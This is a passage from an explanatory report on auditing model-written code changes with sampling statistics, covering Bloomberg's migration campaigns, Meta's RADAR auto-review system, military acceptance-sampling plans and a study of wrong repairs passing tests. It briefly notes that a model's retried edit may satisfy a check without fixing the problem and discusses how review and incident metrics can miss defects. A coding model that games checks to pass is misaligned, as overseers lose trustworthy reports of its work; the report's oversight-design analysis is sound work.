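| No decision | 1,176 (57.7%) | 199 (67.7%) |

Owners had reasons other than defects to reject or ignore a change, so the rejection rates are not defect rates, like the share of code that Google's developers changed. Both migrations had low priority and no deadline, and the owning team had to test the changes and bear the risk of deploying them. Bloomberg also assigned a part-time engineer to support reviews in the C++ campaign.

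Rejected changes were often useful. In 34 of the 51 repositories where owners rejected a Python pull request, the owners later completed the migration themselves, and 14 of them reused most of the model's changes. One developer called a pull request very useful but said that part of it had broken some unit tests. Other owners closed their pull requests only because they couldn't push corrections to the bot's branch.

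Bloomberg's figures don't show the defect rate of either migration, because even a merged change can be wrong. All defect rates below are therefore hypothetical.

### Why one pooled rate would mislead

If 10% of the Python pull requests and 1% of the C++ ones were defective, there would be about 29 defective Python changes and 20 defective C++ changes. The pooled rate would be 49 in 2,333, or 2.1%. That rate is correct for the whole lot, but a Python team that relied on it would underestimate its risk almost fivefold, and a C++ team would overestimate its risk about twofold.

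The pooled rate also depends on the mix of Python and C++ changes. If Bloomberg's next batch contained equal numbers of each, the pooled rate would rise to 5.5%, even though neither pipeline had got worse.

Even if reviewers read 300 pull requests drawn at random from the whole lot and find no defects, the lot could still plausibly contain 21 defective ones, at 95% confidence. That is 0.9% of the lot, but if all 21 were Python changes, 7% of the Python changes would be defective.

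### Choosing the strata

Edits in a useful stratum are likely to fail at a similar rate, and that rate should differ from the rate in other strata. The auditor must also be able to assign every edit to a stratum before judging any of them.

Code construct is an obvious way to divide the sample, because some constructs are harder to rewrite than others. Islam, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *MigrateLib*, had models replace one Python library with another in 314 real migrations. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got every simple removal right, but only 77% of the changes in which an argument needed a new type or value. Those rates are too old to predict a current model's errors, but their ranking of constructs by difficulty may be a reasonable first guess. A parser can easily sort edits by construct.

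Test coverage matters because a passing test suite is evidence only about the lines it runs. Islam and colleagues could run the tests for 46 of their migrations, and the tests reached the changed code in only 27 of these. An auditor can use a coverage tool to separate the edits that at least one test executes from the rest.

Bloomberg's 18 Python categories are repository types. Its pipeline produced a pull request for 80% of the tasks in the simplest of the three categories that had their own prompts, and for about 55% in the other two. Most failures were by design, because the pipeline stopped when it couldn't complete a task safely. The percentages therefore show which repositories were difficult, but they aren't defect rates. Repository size may also affect difficulty. Corchero and colleagues cite a benchmark, RepoMod-Bench, on which pass rates fell from 91.3% for repositories under 10,000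 lines to 15.3% for those over 50,000.

Bloomberg's pipeline logs record the number of failed validations. When a check failed, the pipeline called the model again with the error messages, up to three times. An edit that passed on its third attempt may have satisfied the check without fixing the underlying problem. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) provides indirect support for this suspicion, citing a finding by Ehsani and colleagues that failed pull requests from coding agents tend to be larger and to fail more automated checks.

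Unusual edits take a little more work to identify. In the account-identifier example, most edits only replace `int` with `long`. A script can replace all variable names with placeholders, group the identical edits, and put those that match no large group in a separate stratum. An unusual edit is worth reading, but it may be the correct response to unusual code.

Consequence of failure differs from the other five because it doesn't have to predict defects. Barrak and colleagues studied files that configure servers, networks and access rights, where a change can open a network path or grant a permission as soon as someone applies it. The team may want a stricter limit for such changes even if the model handles them well.

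A team can't divide the sample by all of these characteristics at once, because six characteristics with two levels each make 64 strata, and 300 readings would give an average of fewer than five per stratum. Junker (2012), in *Stratified Sampling Examples*, reports experiments by the statistician William Cochran in which two to six strata were enough to improve precision and further strata added less and less. For Bloomberg, the first division is by language, and the next might be by model version, since the company moved from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 during the Python campaign.

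Each edit's stratum also has to stay the same once the team has assigned it. Bloomberg first tried classifying its Python packages with a model but stopped, partly because the model could put the same package in different categories on different runs. It looked the packages up in a precomputed registry instead.

A model's judgement can still define strata if the team stores it before the draw. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) uses 823 automatic checks, themselves generated code, to test whether coding agents follow a project's rules for contributions. Claude Opus 5 reviewed all the checks, and its verdicts defined the strata. A script with a recorded random seed then drew 150 checks for two human raters, who had not written or reviewed any of the 823. The paper did not count the model's verdicts as human validation.

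### Dividing 300 readings

Suppose Bloomberg could afford to audit 300 of its 2,333 pull requests, with the pull request as the inspection unit. The simplest division gives each stratum the same share of the sample as it has of the lot:

nₕ = n × Nₕ / N

Here n is the total number of readings, N is the size of the lot, and nₕ and Nₕ are the corresponding numbers for stratum h. Under this proportional allocation, Python gets 300 × 294/2,333, or about 38 readings, and C++ gets 262.

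If all 38 Python readings are clean, the formula used for Google's lot gives an upper limit of 7.6% on Python's defect rate. The exact calculation for a stratum of 294 allows up to 20 defective pull requests, or 6.8%. If all 262 C++ readings are clean, the upper limit for C++ would be about 1.1%. Proportional allocation therefore provides less information about the Python changes, which Bloomberg's pipeline was less able to verify.

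The other standard division takes account of how variable each stratum is. Alexander Chuprov derived it in 1923, and it bears the name of Jerzy Neyman, who rediscovered it in 1934:

nₕ = n × NₕSₕ / (N₁S₁ + N₂S₂ + …)

Sₕ is the standard deviation within the stratum. For edits that are either right or wrong, it is √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)), where pₕ is the stratum's defect rate. If nearly every edit in a stratum is right, the standard deviation is small, so reading a few edits is enough to estimate the defect rate closely.

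At the assumed defect rates of 10% for Python and 1% for C++, the standard deviations are 0.300 and 0.0995. Multiplying each by its stratum's size gives 88.2 and 202.9, so Neyman allocation assigns Python 88.2/291.1, or 30%, of the sample. That is 91 readings, which leaves 209 for C++. If all 91 Python readings were clean, the formula's limit on Python's defect rate would fall to 3.2%.

Neyman allocation minimises the sampling error of the estimated overall rate, but only if the assumed rates are about right. The lecture notes *Stratified Sampling* (2025) warn that with badly guessed standard deviations it can do worse than a simple random sample. The table shows how much worse, using Bloomberg's hypothetical lot. It gives the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error in the overall rate, in percentage points. The middle column applies if the guessed rates of 10% and 1% are correct,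 and the last applies if both strata are really 2% defective.

| Readings, Python / C++ | Error if rates are 10% and 1% | Error if both are 2% |
|---|---|---|
| No strata, 300 in all | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 38 / 262 (proportional) | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 64 / 236 (halfway) | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 91 / 209 (Neyman) | 0.66 | 0.82 |

If the guess is right, 300 readings divided by Neyman's method are as precise as about 400 readings without strata. The team loses some precision if the guess is wrong, but not a disastrous amount. The halfway division gets most of the gain with less risk. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, an article from Statistics Canada, studies such compromises and proves that precision changes little near the best one, so the team doesn't need to find it exactly.

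A team with no earlier campaign to base its assumed rates on could first read 20 or 30 edits in each stratum and use those results to divide the rest of the sample, as long as the plan describes both stages before the first draw.

The cost of each reading can also change how the readings are divided. A reviewer may be able to judge a C++ change from the build file and test results, but have to deploy a Python program to see whether it works. *Stratified Sampling* gives a version of Neyman's formula that divides each stratum's product NₕSₕ by the square root of the cost of one reading. If a Python change took four times as long to judge as a C++ change, Python's share of 300 readings would fall from 91 to 54. This allocation gives the most precise overall estimate for a given budget, which may not be what the Python teams need.

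### Weighting the results

When the team reads Python changes at a higher rate than C++ changes, dividing the number of defects in the sample by 300 can misstate the defect rate of the whole lot. Suppose reviewers find 9 defects in 91 Python pull requests and 2 in 209 C++ ones. The raw rate is 11/300, or 3.7%, which is too high because Python makes up 30% of the sample but only 13% of the lot.

The correct estimate multiplies each stratum's sample rate by its share of the lot and adds the results:

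p̂ = (N₁/N) × p̂₁ + (N₂/N) × p̂₂ + …

For these results, the weighted estimate is 0.126 × 9.9% + 0.874 × 0.96%, or 2.1%. Junker shows that this estimate is unbiased (it equals the true rate on average over repeated samples), however the team divides the readings. Under proportional allocation, the weighted and raw rates are the same apart from rounding, so proportional samples are easier to explain.

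The uncertainty is harder to calculate than the estimate. The usual formula adds up the variance from each stratum:

Var(p̂) = Σ (Nₕ/N)² × (1 − nₕ/Nₕ) × p̂ₕ(1 − p̂ₕ)/(nₕ − 1)

The second factor accounts for the lower uncertainty that comes from reading a large part of a stratum. For the example, the formula gives a standard error of 0.65 percentage points and a conventional 95% interval from about 0.8% to 3.4%.

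That interval is less reliable than it looks because about three quarters of the calculated variance comes from the C++ stratum, where the reviewers found only two defects. If they had found none, the formula would have treated the C++ defect rate as known to be exactly zero and wrongly narrowed the interval.

Barrak and colleagues ran into this difficulty in a real stratified audit. They had used a model to label more than 230,000 pull requests by kind of change and any reason for rejection. To measure the model's errors, one of them checked 480 labels, 30 from each of 16 strata. Half of the strata held labels that a second model had disagreed with, since disagreement suggested an error. When they simulated the audit, their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in only 81% of draws for kinds of change and 90% for reasons for rejection, mainly because some classes were rare. They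 added a second, wider interval and treated a difference between groups as established only if both intervals excluded zero. The same problem is likely in an audit of code edits with a defect rate near 1%. For a stratum with few defects, a one-sided limit calculated directly from the binomial or hypergeometric formula is safer.

### One verdict for the lot or one for every stratum

To rule out a 5% defect rate with 95% confidence, a team needs to review 59 sampled changes and find no defects. If it draws the sample from the whole lot, the guarantee applies only to the lot as a whole. A defect rate just under 5% across 2,333 pull requests could mean 116 defective ones. If those were all Python changes, nearly 40% of the Python changes would be wrong.

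To rule out 5% in each stratum, the team needs about 59 clean readings from each, or 118 in all. Even a proportional sample of 300 would not be enough, because it would include only 38 Python changes. Neyman's division of 91 and 209 meets the requirement, though it was not designed to. To judge each stratum, the team should calculate each sample size separately and use the weights only for the overall estimate.

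Public health surveys combine the two purposes in this way. *A Multicountry Comparison of Three Coverage Evaluation Survey Sampling Methodologies* describes a method for districts where health workers have distributed medicines against tropical diseases. Surveyors divide a district into five supervisory areas and make 19 selections in each. They can judge each area as a separate lot, then treat the areas as strata to estimate coverage for the whole district.

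The more strata a team tests, the more likely it is to make at least one mistake, a problem known as multiple comparisons. How much this matters depends on how the team uses the results.

If the team merges the lot only when every stratum passes, it doesn't need a stricter test for each one. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, proved this for products that must meet several standards at once, such as upholstery fabric that has to be strong, colourfast and fire-resistant. Suppose the Python stratum is over the limit. The team can accept the lot only if Python passes its own test, which happens at most 5% of the time, regardless of the other strata. The consumer's risk therefore stays at or below 5%, whether there are two strata or eighteen.

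Requiring every stratum to pass increases the producer's risk of having a good lot rejected. If the true defect rate is only 0.1% everywhere, and each stratum gets 59 readings with c = 0, the chance that every stratum passes is 94% with one stratum, 89% with two, and 35% with eighteen. A larger sample with a higher acceptance number reduces these false alarms, as it did for Google's lot.

The consumer's risk grows if the team merges each stratum that passes and holds back the others. With eighteen bad strata, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 60%. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk by the number of strata. To keep the total risk at 5%, each stratum then needs 72 clean readings if there are two strata and 115 if there are eighteen. The same correction applies if the team publishes an upper limit for every stratum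 and wants all the limits to hold at once.

### Strata too small to sample

Those numbers assume a large stratum. A small one may have fewer than 59 edits to read. In a stratum of 20 pull requests, a 5% defect rate means that one is defective. As with a single wrong edit in Google's lot, reviewers have to read 95% of the stratum, or 19 of the 20, to have a 95% chance of including it.

Even if the team relaxes the limit, it still has to read many of the 20 pull requests. It has to read 16 to rule out two defective ones, a rate of 10%, and 10 to rule out four, a rate of 20%.

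Bloomberg's Python categories show how quickly the number of required readings grows as the sample is divided more finely. The table gives the number of clean readings needed to rule out a 5% defect rate with 95% confidence, calculated exactly for each category's size.

| Stratum | Pull requests | Defects at 5% or just above | Clean readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All C++ | 2,039 | 102 | 58 |
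| All Python | 294 | 15 | 52 |
| Python, old packaging only | 105 | 6 | 41 |
| Python, only metadata missing | 77 | 4 | 40 |
| Python, broken packaging | 30 | 2 | 23 |
| Python, all other categories | 82 | 5 | 37 |

Treating Python as one stratum requires reading 52 pull requests, while dividing it into four requires reading 141, almost half of the Python total. The last row still combines 15 categories that average five or six pull requests each, and certifying each category separately would require reading practically all of their pull requests.

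The model may also do worst in small categories. Bloomberg decided that a category with about 20 repositories or fewer did not justify its own prompt, so the model had only generic instructions there. The pipeline sensibly labelled these pull requests as starting points for the owning team, implying that someone should read them before merging. When a small stratum matters and its edits may be unreliable, the team should read all of it, which adds little work to an audit of 300. Otherwise, the team can combine it with a similar stratum before drawing the sample and accept that the verdict will not apply to each one separately.

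### Strata that do not predict defects

Dividing a lot improves the overall estimate only if the strata have different defect rates. Junker compares a simple random sample of 30 balls with a stratified sample of ten from each of three urns. Stratifying gains nothing when 10%, 20% and 30% of the balls are yellow, but cuts the variance to about 62% of the simple random sample's when the proportions are 10%, 50% and 90%. Defect rates in a batch worth merging are all fairly low, so they can't differ nearly that much. This is why proportional allocation reduced the error for Bloomberg's hypothetical lot only from 0.78 to 0.76 percentage points, even though one stratum was ten times as defective as the other.

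Most of the additional gain comes from reading more edits from the more variable stratum. Zuev (2013) shows that the advantage of Neyman allocation over proportional allocation depends on how much the strata's standard deviations differ, and disappears when they are equal. Dividing edits by the first letter of the file name, for example, complicates the audit without making it more informative.

An uninformative stratum is harmless unless the team chooses it after seeing the results. Suppose reviewers find six defects in a simple random sample and then look for a characteristic they share. Any characteristic shared by half of all the edits has a 1 in 32 chance of putting all six defects on the same side by luck. If the team tries twenty unrelated characteristics of this kind, there is a 47% chance that at least one appears to separate the defects perfectly. The team might then read every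 edit on the side with the defects, merge the other side as clean, and report too low a defect rate for the merged edits, because it drew the boundary around defects it had already found.

A pattern found this way may still be real, and worth searching the whole lot for. But the team can't use the same sample to certify the edits outside the pattern. To certify those, it has to define the new strata in writing and draw a fresh random sample from the part it wants to merge, without counting the edits it has already read and found clean.

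## Meta's automated review: sampling a continuing stream

Google's and Bloomberg's migrations each had an end, so an auditor could treat each one as a finite batch. At Meta, model-written changes arrive every day from many campaigns at once. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), a system that merges many of these changes without any person reading them. RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them into the shared codebase.

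Meta built RADAR because its reviewers were falling behind. In one year, the number of changes per developer rose 51%, and the amount of code in each change that a person landed roughly doubled. Coding agents accounted for most of the growth. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

RADAR checks every change by machine and sends the riskier ones to people, rather than using acceptance sampling. Factories developed other methods for continuous production, and these could help Meta estimate how many landed changes are wrong.

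### How a change gets through without a reader

RADAR treats a change differently depending on what wrote it. A deterministic codemod can receive blanket approval. Meta vets the codemod once, and its changes then skip both the risk score and the model reviewer.

A codemod that calls a language model can't get blanket approval, because its output may vary with the surrounding code. Each of its changes must pass three layers of checks. The first is a set of fixed rules that exclude, among other things, open-source code and code subject to American financial-reporting law.

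The second layer is the Diff Risk Score, which predicts whether a change will cause a production incident ("diff" is Meta's word for a proposed change). The score comes from a Llama language model that Meta trained further on the company's past changes, according to *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues. RADAR compares the score with a percentile threshold. At P20, only the 20% of changes with the lowest risk scores can pass.

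In the third layer, a model reads the code and sorts each part of the change into safe kinds, such as removing dead code or adding a test, and risky kinds, such as a logic error. The change passes only if every part is safe and the model gives a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A change that fails at any layer goes to a human reviewer.

Meta also has an agent called RACER, which works from runbooks. A runbook is a saved prompt for one kind of job, such as migrating code to a new framework. To qualify for automatic landing, a runbook must have had no production incidents, few reverts, and few rejections by people over the previous 60 days, with enough landed changes in that time to judge it by. The usual threshold is P20, but runbooks with strong records can move to P50, which lets through the safer half of all changes. Meta can also block a runbook permanently.

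Each runbook has a daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 changes. If a runbook at the highest cap started getting 5% of its changes wrong, it could land 100 wrong changes a day until somebody noticed. At the lowest cap, it would land one every two days.

### Why few reverts need not mean few defects

Adams and colleagues report that RADAR-reviewed changes have one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the production incident rate of other changes. Those differences are much too large to be chance. They are good evidence that RADAR has not caused many visible failures, but they don't measure how many landed changes are wrong.

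One reason for the gap is that RADAR selects low-risk changes. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of changes would then cause the remaining 40% of incidents, so an unflagged change would be less than a thirteenth as likely to cause an incident as a flagged one, even before any review. RADAR also applies other filters, so selection alone could explain much of the gap. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random.

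The other reason is that people have to notice a defect before they can revert it. Suppose 2% of changes are wrong both inside and outside RADAR. If people find and revert half of the wrong changes outside RADAR but only a sixth of those inside it, RADAR's revert rate will be a third of the rate outside, even though the defect rates are the same. People could plausibly miss more defects inside RADAR, because nobody may have read those changes closely, and a mistake in a logging statement or a test can stay hidden for a long time. Adams and colleagues also note that engineers may fix a regression without recording an incident, and that some reverts are only precautions.

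The denominator is a smaller problem. The paper gives both rates "out of RADAR reviewed diffs", which include about 204,000 that RADAR did not land. If the paper counts reverts and incidents only among landed changes but divides by all reviewed ones, the revert rate per landed change would be 1.6 times the reported rate, or a little over half the rate for other changes. The incident rate would be about one thirty-first of the rate for other changes.

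RADAR's entry rules partly rely on the same signals. Suppose a runbook has landed 1,000 changes in 60 days, 50 of them wrong, and each wrong change has a 2% chance of causing a recorded incident. The chance of no incidents is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, so a runbook that is wrong 5% of the time would often look reliable if judged by incidents. Human rejections could reveal the problem, but people have fewer chances to reject a runbook's changes as more of them land automatically.

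Meta has also used reverts and incidents to judge a looser risk threshold. When it moved the threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile, Adams and colleagues saw no sign in either measure that safety had worsened. Neither measure would necessarily show a rise in defects that go unnoticed.

### What a random audit would add

The paper reports no random audit of landed changes. Meta could easily add one to RADAR, because approved bot changes already wait for a set period before landing, and a person can still reject them during that time. At its busiest, RADAR reviews about 25,000 changes a day and approves roughly 60%. If Meta held back a random 1% of the approved changes for full human review, reviewers would have about 150 to read each day.

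Suppose reviewers read 2,000 changes, drawn at random from the 331,720 that RADAR landed, and find ten defects. The estimated defect rate would be 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.24% to 0.92%, or between about 800 and 3,050 wrong changes in the codebase. Meta could then check how many of the ten defects had led to a revert or an incident. If only one had, Meta's usual safety measures, which count reverts and incidents, would be missing most defects.

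The readers should also receive some changes that RADAR sent to people, without being told which are which. Otherwise they could relax, knowing that RADAR had already approved every change. Comparing the two groups also tests RADAR's selection, since the changes it approved should have a lower defect rate.

Random reading is a poor way to find bugs, and Meta has good reasons to direct reviewers to the riskiest changes. In a randomised trial on more than 15,000 changes from the riskiest 5%, Paraspatki and colleagues found that assigning an extra reviewer increased the share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold by 9.56%, while reviewing time rose by only 0.45%. This result is based on risk scores, and the trial did not establish how many defects remained.

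A hypothetical batch of 10,000 changes, 100 of them wrong, shows why a team may want both kinds of review. If the risk score finds defects as well as it finds incidents in the example above, reading the riskiest 1,000 changes uncovers 60 wrong ones, whereas reading 1,000 at random uncovers about ten. But the team can use those 60 defects to judge the 9,000 unread changes only if the score is as good as it believes. It can check the score by reading a random sample of 500 from those 9,000. If only 40 defects remain there, the sample should contain about two. If it contains ten, the estimate rises to 180 remaining defects, which would mean the score misses most of them.

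Meta trains the score on past incidents, so it is unlikely to reflect faults that nobody recorded. Random audits could supply examples of those faults, but the team would need to keep drawing new random samples to test the retrained score.

### Tian Pan's proposal

tianpan.co's *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output*, a July 2026 essay by Tian Pan, proposes that software teams use manufacturing's sampling tables for the work of AI agents. The essay describes a team whose agents opened forty pull requests in a week. The team read the six that touched payments, skimmed a few others, and merged the rest because the automatic tests passed. This seems to be common. The essay cites a study of popular open-source projects in which 61% of agent-written pull requests had no recorded review activity at all.

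The essay's best argument is that this team already has an operating characteristic curve, because its habits lead it to accept bad batches with some probability. The team doesn't know that probability, and its records wouldn't show it if the agents' defect rate doubled next month. With a sampling plan, the team may still accept bad work, but it can calculate how often and decide whether to read more.

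Under the proposal, a lot is one workflow's output over a set period, such as a week of dependency updates. The team chooses a tolerable defect rate for each kind of work, perhaps 4% for cosmetic faults in documentation and 0.1% for wrong refund decisions. A published table gives the sample size and the acceptance number. If the sample contains more defects than the acceptance number, people read the rest of the lot and audit the workflow's recent merges.

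As of October 2026, no organisation appears to have published a statistical plan for accepting model-written edits. Researchers have randomly audited generated code, as in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, but that audit had no acceptance number and was not used to accept or reject any batch. The proposal is therefore untested on code, although its probabilities are easy to calculate.

### The acceptance quality limit

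The tables in Pan's proposal use the acceptance quality limit, or AQL. The Department of Defense defined it as the worst process average that is still satisfactory when sampling a continuous series of lots. A lot at the AQL should usually pass, and the plan can also accept lots that are worse. The AQL doesn't entitle a supplier to knowingly deliver defects.

For a lot of 3,200 edits and an AQL of 1%, the military standard's normal plan takes 125 readings and accepts up to three defects. The tightened plan also takes 125 readings but accepts only up to two defects. The reduced plan takes 50 readings and rejects the lot at four defects. If there are two or three defects in those 50 readings, the lot passes, but the next lot goes back to normal inspection. The table gives each plan's chance of accepting a lot, using the Poisson approximation.

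| True defect rate | Normal | Tightened | Reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 87% | 99.8% |
| 2% | 76% | 54% | 98% |
| 3% | 48% | 28% | 93% |
| 5% | 13% | 5% | 76% |
| 10% | 0.2% | under 0.1% | 27% |

With an AQL of 1%, normal inspection accepts a lot with a 3% defect rate nearly half the time. Each plan is designed to protect a good producer from having lots rejected, and the consumer's protection comes mainly from changing the plan when several lots in a series do badly.

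Smaller lots get less protection. For the forty pull requests in Pan's example, an AQL of 1% calls for 13 readings and c = 0. The lot then passes 45% of the time if two of the forty are defective, and 19% of the time if four are. An AQL of 0.1%, as for the refund decisions, requires at least 125 readings. Even if the team accepts no defects in that sample, a large lot that is 1% defective passes 29% of the time.

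### Switching between normal, tightened and reduced inspection

A new series starts on normal inspection. Under the Department of Defense's rules, the team moves to tightened inspection as soon as two of five or fewer consecutive lots fail. It returns to normal inspection after five consecutive lots pass. If five lots fail during tightened inspection, the team stops accepting lots by sample until somebody corrects the process.

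If every lot contained 3,200 edits and 3% of them were wrong, the team would on average receive four lots before these rules moved it to tightened inspection, and about two of those would pass. It would then receive about seven more before the scheme stopped the workflow, again with about two passing. In total, about four of the eleven lots would pass, carrying about 350 wrong edits into the codebase. The scheme would stop the bad workflow, but several weeks late if lots arrived weekly. If 2% of the edits were wrong, the move to tightened inspection alone would take about ten lots.

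A team can also earn lighter inspection. The military standard allows it after ten consecutive lots have passed, provided that their samples contained few defects in total and production is steady. Instron's *Acceptance Sampling*, a software help page, describes a newer rule based on points. For a plan with an acceptance number of two or more, a lot scores three points if it would have passed at the next stricter AQL, and otherwise the score returns to zero. Lighter inspection requires 30 points. With 125 readings and an AQL of 1%, that means ten lots in a row with no more than two defects in each sample. A workflow with a steady 0.5% defect rate has a 77% chance of achieving this in its first ten lots. The chance falls to 24% at a 1% defect rate and 0.2% at 2%, so a bad but steady workflow is unlikely to earn lighter inspection by luck.

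The current international standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), goes further and lets a qualified producer skip inspection of some lots. The skipped lots must be chosen at random, so the producer can't predict which ones they will be. RADAR's runbooks also get lighter treatment after a good record, but their record is judged by how few incidents, reverts and rejections they have, whereas the producer's is based on random samples.

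Deming's objection to acceptance sampling still applies to the individual lots. If every edit in a workflow has the same chance of error, the unsampled edits in a failed lot are no more likely to be wrong than those in a lot that passed. Rejecting the lot helps only because people then read and correct it. But the accumulated samples also provide an estimate of the workflow's defect rate, which is needed to apply Deming's rule.

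### A single migration needs a limiting quality

Switching rules can't protect a team that merges only one lot. A one-off migration that is 3% defective will pass normal inspection nearly half the time, and the team will have no later lot on which to tighten the plan.

The Department of Defense designed its tables for a continuing series and advised users with an isolated lot to choose a plan by its limiting quality. This is the defect rate at which the lot should have only a small chance, usually 5% or 10%, of passing. For the plan with 125 readings and c = 3, the limiting quality at a 10% risk is about 5.3%, far above the 1% AQL in the plan's name. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020), a separate part of the international standard, lists plans by limiting quality for unique lots and for series too short for switching rules.

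If a team wants a lot that is 3% defective to pass only 10% of the time, it must read 223 edits instead of 125 with c = 3. A lot that is 1% defective then fails 19% of the time, and the team must read all of it when it fails. Reading 393 edits with c = 7 lowers that failure rate to about 5%, while the 3% lot still passes only 10% of the time. The one-off migration therefore needs about three times as much reading as a lot in a series.

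This was the approach for Google's hypothetical lot of 65,000 edits. An AQL table is better suited to a workflow that runs every week and changes little.

### Dodge's plan for a moving line

Auditing in lots is awkward when changes arrive continuously, because the first changes may be out of date by the time a team has collected 3,200 to audit. In 1943, Harold Dodge published a sampling plan for inspecting goods as they come off a production line, without dividing them into lots.

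*A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes how continuous sampling works. The inspector examines every unit until a set number in a row, i, are free of defects. The inspector then examines only a fraction, f, of the units, chosen at random. When one of them is defective, full inspection starts again.

If each unit has the same probability p of being defective, the long-run share of units that the inspector examines is:

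F = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁱ)

The inspector corrects every defect found, so the defect rate after inspection is p × (1 − F). The table shows this rate for a hypothetical stream of edits with i = 100 and f = 10%.

| Defect rate before inspection | Share of edits read | Defect rate after inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15% | 0.42% |
| 1% | 23% | 0.77% |
| 2% | 46% | 1.09% |
| 3% | 70% | 0.90% |
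| 5% | 95% | 0.25% |

The defect rate after inspection never exceeds about 1.09% in the long run, however bad the incoming edits are, because people read more of the edits when the stream is worse. It would be natural to run the plan separately for each prompt recipe. People would read every edit from a new recipe at first, and if the recipe was good, they would soon read only one in ten.

The plan requires reviewers who can start reading every edit at short notice. With an incoming defect rate of 2%, each period of full inspection lasts 327 edits on average. At 5% it lasts almost 3,400, because runs of 100 clean edits are rare. At that higher rate, reviewers of a Meta runbook running at the cap of 2,000 changes a day would have to read every change for more than a day and a half on average. A team without enough reviewers would have to pause the runbook until they caught up. If it let unread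 edits through instead, the 1.09% limit would no longer hold.

The limit also assumes that the process is in statistical control. *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, by Derman, Johns and Lieberman, defines this as every item having the same probability of being defective, independently of the others. Lieberman proved in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* (1953) that Dodge's plan guarantees a different limit without that assumption.

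In the worst case, every edit is right during full inspection and every edit is wrong once sampling begins. After 100 clean edits, an average of nine wrong ones pass unread before the inspector examines the tenth and returns to full inspection. Nine wrong edits in every 110 is a defect rate of 8.2%, more than seven times the limit for a steady process.

### Changes that break the record

A model workflow could come close to that worst case without anybody intending it. A recipe might qualify for light inspection with one model, and the team might then switch to a new model the following week. The past samples are evidence about the old combination of model, prompt and code, and the new one may fail in different ways even if it is better on average. ISO intends its AQL scheme for lots from one producer using one production process, and tells users with several processes to apply it to each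 separately.

Suppose a workflow with a 0.2% defect rate has qualified for reduced inspection, and a model update raises the rate to 5%. The first lot of 3,200 edits from the new model has a 76% chance of passing. If it passes, about 157 of the edits nobody read will be wrong. There is a 71% chance that this lot's sample contains at least two defects, which would return the next lot to normal inspection, but by then the team may have merged the first lot. If the team had returned to normal inspection when it changed the model, the first lot would have had only a 13% chance of passing.

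Changing the prompt can also change the defect rate. An engineer may add a sentence to fix one common mistake and cause another elsewhere. Even when the model and prompt stay fixed, the defect rate can change with the target code. For instance, a campaign may finish the small, well-tested services and move on to an old program with few tests. The team might not think of this as a change to the process.

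RADAR keeps a 60-day record for each runbook. Adams and colleagues list four eligibility criteria for runbooks (past record, daily cap, risk threshold and denylist), and none requires the record to restart when the underlying model changes. If the model changed on day 50, most of the record would cover the previous model's edits, and wrong edits from the last ten days might not yet have caused any incidents.

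The military standard ends reduced inspection when production becomes irregular or other conditions warrant it. A software team can apply this rule by recording the model version, the full prompt and the part of the codebase for every edit, and returning to normal inspection whenever one of them changes. Under Dodge's plan, such a change would restart full inspection until 100 edits in a row were clean.

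Frequent restarts make it harder to qualify for lighter inspection. With weekly lots, qualifying takes ten weeks under the rules above, so a team that updates its model every two months would never qualify. Bloomberg changed models during a single campaign. A team that changes models this often can still use the tables, but it should budget for normal inspection throughout. If the campaign will end after a few lots, the team should choose a plan by limiting quality from the start.

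## An API-migration experiment: inspectors that miss defects

A sample of 299 edits is large enough to catch a 1% defect rate only if the inspector recognises every defective edit in it. But a reviewer can read a wrong edit and approve it, and a test suite can pass one. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, measured how often wrong repairs pass a test after a software upgrade. A team can use their figures to calculate how many more edits it must read when its inspectors miss defects.

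### Repairs that run cleanly and give wrong results

An application programming interface, or API, is the set of functions and behaviours that other programs rely on. The study covers 60 documented API changes in newer versions of Python, Node.js (which runs JavaScript outside a browser) and SQLite (a small database). Some changes are loud, meaning that the new version has dropped a function and the old program crashes. Others are silent, meaning that the old program still runs but behaves differently. For example, Python's `sum()` now returns a slightly more accurate total for decimal numbers, so a program's new totals no longer match the ones already stored in a ledger.

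For each of 73 tasks, a model received a requirement, an old program that used to meet it, and the relevant release notes. In the main stages, the model repaired the program by choosing among documented fragments instead of writing code, so the researchers could run every possible repair and learn which ones were wrong. They judged each repair on inputs that no model had seen. The output had to satisfy the requirement and, wherever the requirement determined the result, match what the old program had produced on the old version.

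Before that, the researchers tested each repair on one or more typical inputs, as a team might do before release. Across all the possible repairs for 52 test tasks, this check let through 41% of the wrong ones. Adding one edge-case input per task, written from the release note to exercise the documented change, reduced that to 6.5%. With or without the extra input, the check blocked only 1% of the correct repairs.

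Choosing from a short menu is not much like editing code, so the researchers also had three models write whole programs, with four attempts at each of the 52 tasks. The models were gpt-oss-20b and qwen3.6-35b-a3b, which are open-weight, and GPT-5.6-luna, the low-cost version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

| | gpt-oss-20b | qwen3.6 | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that ran cleanly on the typical input | 137 | 174 | 199 |
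| Wrong programs among them | 43 | 65 | 23 |
| Wrong programs passed, typical input only | 51.7% | 65.3% | 71.3% |
| Wrong programs passed, edge-case input added | 11.4% | 11.3% | 48.1% |

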